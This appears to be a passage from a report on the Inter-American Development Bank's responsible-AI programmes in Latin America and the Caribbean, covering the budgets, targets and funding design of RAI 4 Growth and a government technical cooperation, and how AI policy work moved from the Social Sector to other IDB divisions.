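Two newer projects cover much of the work, one for companies and one for governments. RAI 4 Growth, which aims to help companies adopt standards for responsible AI, has a budget of $3.2 million, about six times that of the first fAIr LAC project. According to IDB documents, IDB Lab provides $1.7 million, and Adigital, a Spanish association for the digital economy, carries out most of the work. The project is meant to benefit investors, startups and other small companies.

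IDB's *Apoyo al Avance de la IA en América Latina y el Caribe* describes a 2025 technical cooperation of $650,000 for governments, intended to complement fAIr LAC. Unlike the founding paper, it has numerical targets, including 52 officials trained, three pilots and four national or sectoral AI strategies. Governments will get money for pilots in the order they apply, until it runs out. This is simple to administer, but it favours ministries that apply quickly over those with the greatest need. It also differs greatly from the founding paper's idea of first asking whether a service needs AI.

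The bank's Innovation for Citizen Services Division runs this project, and the team list includes nobody from the Social Sector. The division belongs to the Institutions for Development department, whose manager, Emilio Pineda, is listed first on the agenda of an IDB regional dialogue on AI policy. *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público*, a later IDB guide for governments, also covers public administration in general. IDB Lab presents fAIr LAC as its own approach to AI governance and promoted the IDB's *fAIr Tech Radar* study in November 2025.

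Much of the general policy work is therefore now done outside the Social Sector, but AI projects in social fields continue. The IDB's *EduIA Hub*, a technical cooperation approved on 23 June 2026, supports a regional laboratory for AI in education at Ceibal, Uruguay's agency for educational technology. The shift in policy work makes sense because courts and tax offices also use AI, and a department for social policy could hardly advise them all. The risk is that reducing inequality, the founding paper's main concern, becomes one aim among many.

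Cabrol also left the Social Sector for IDB Lab. Vargas and colleagues name him, along with Pombo and Rosales, among the 25 contributors to the 2025 framework, but do not state his post or what he contributed. He was therefore still involved in the bank's AI work at the start of 2025, but his position in 2026 is unclear.
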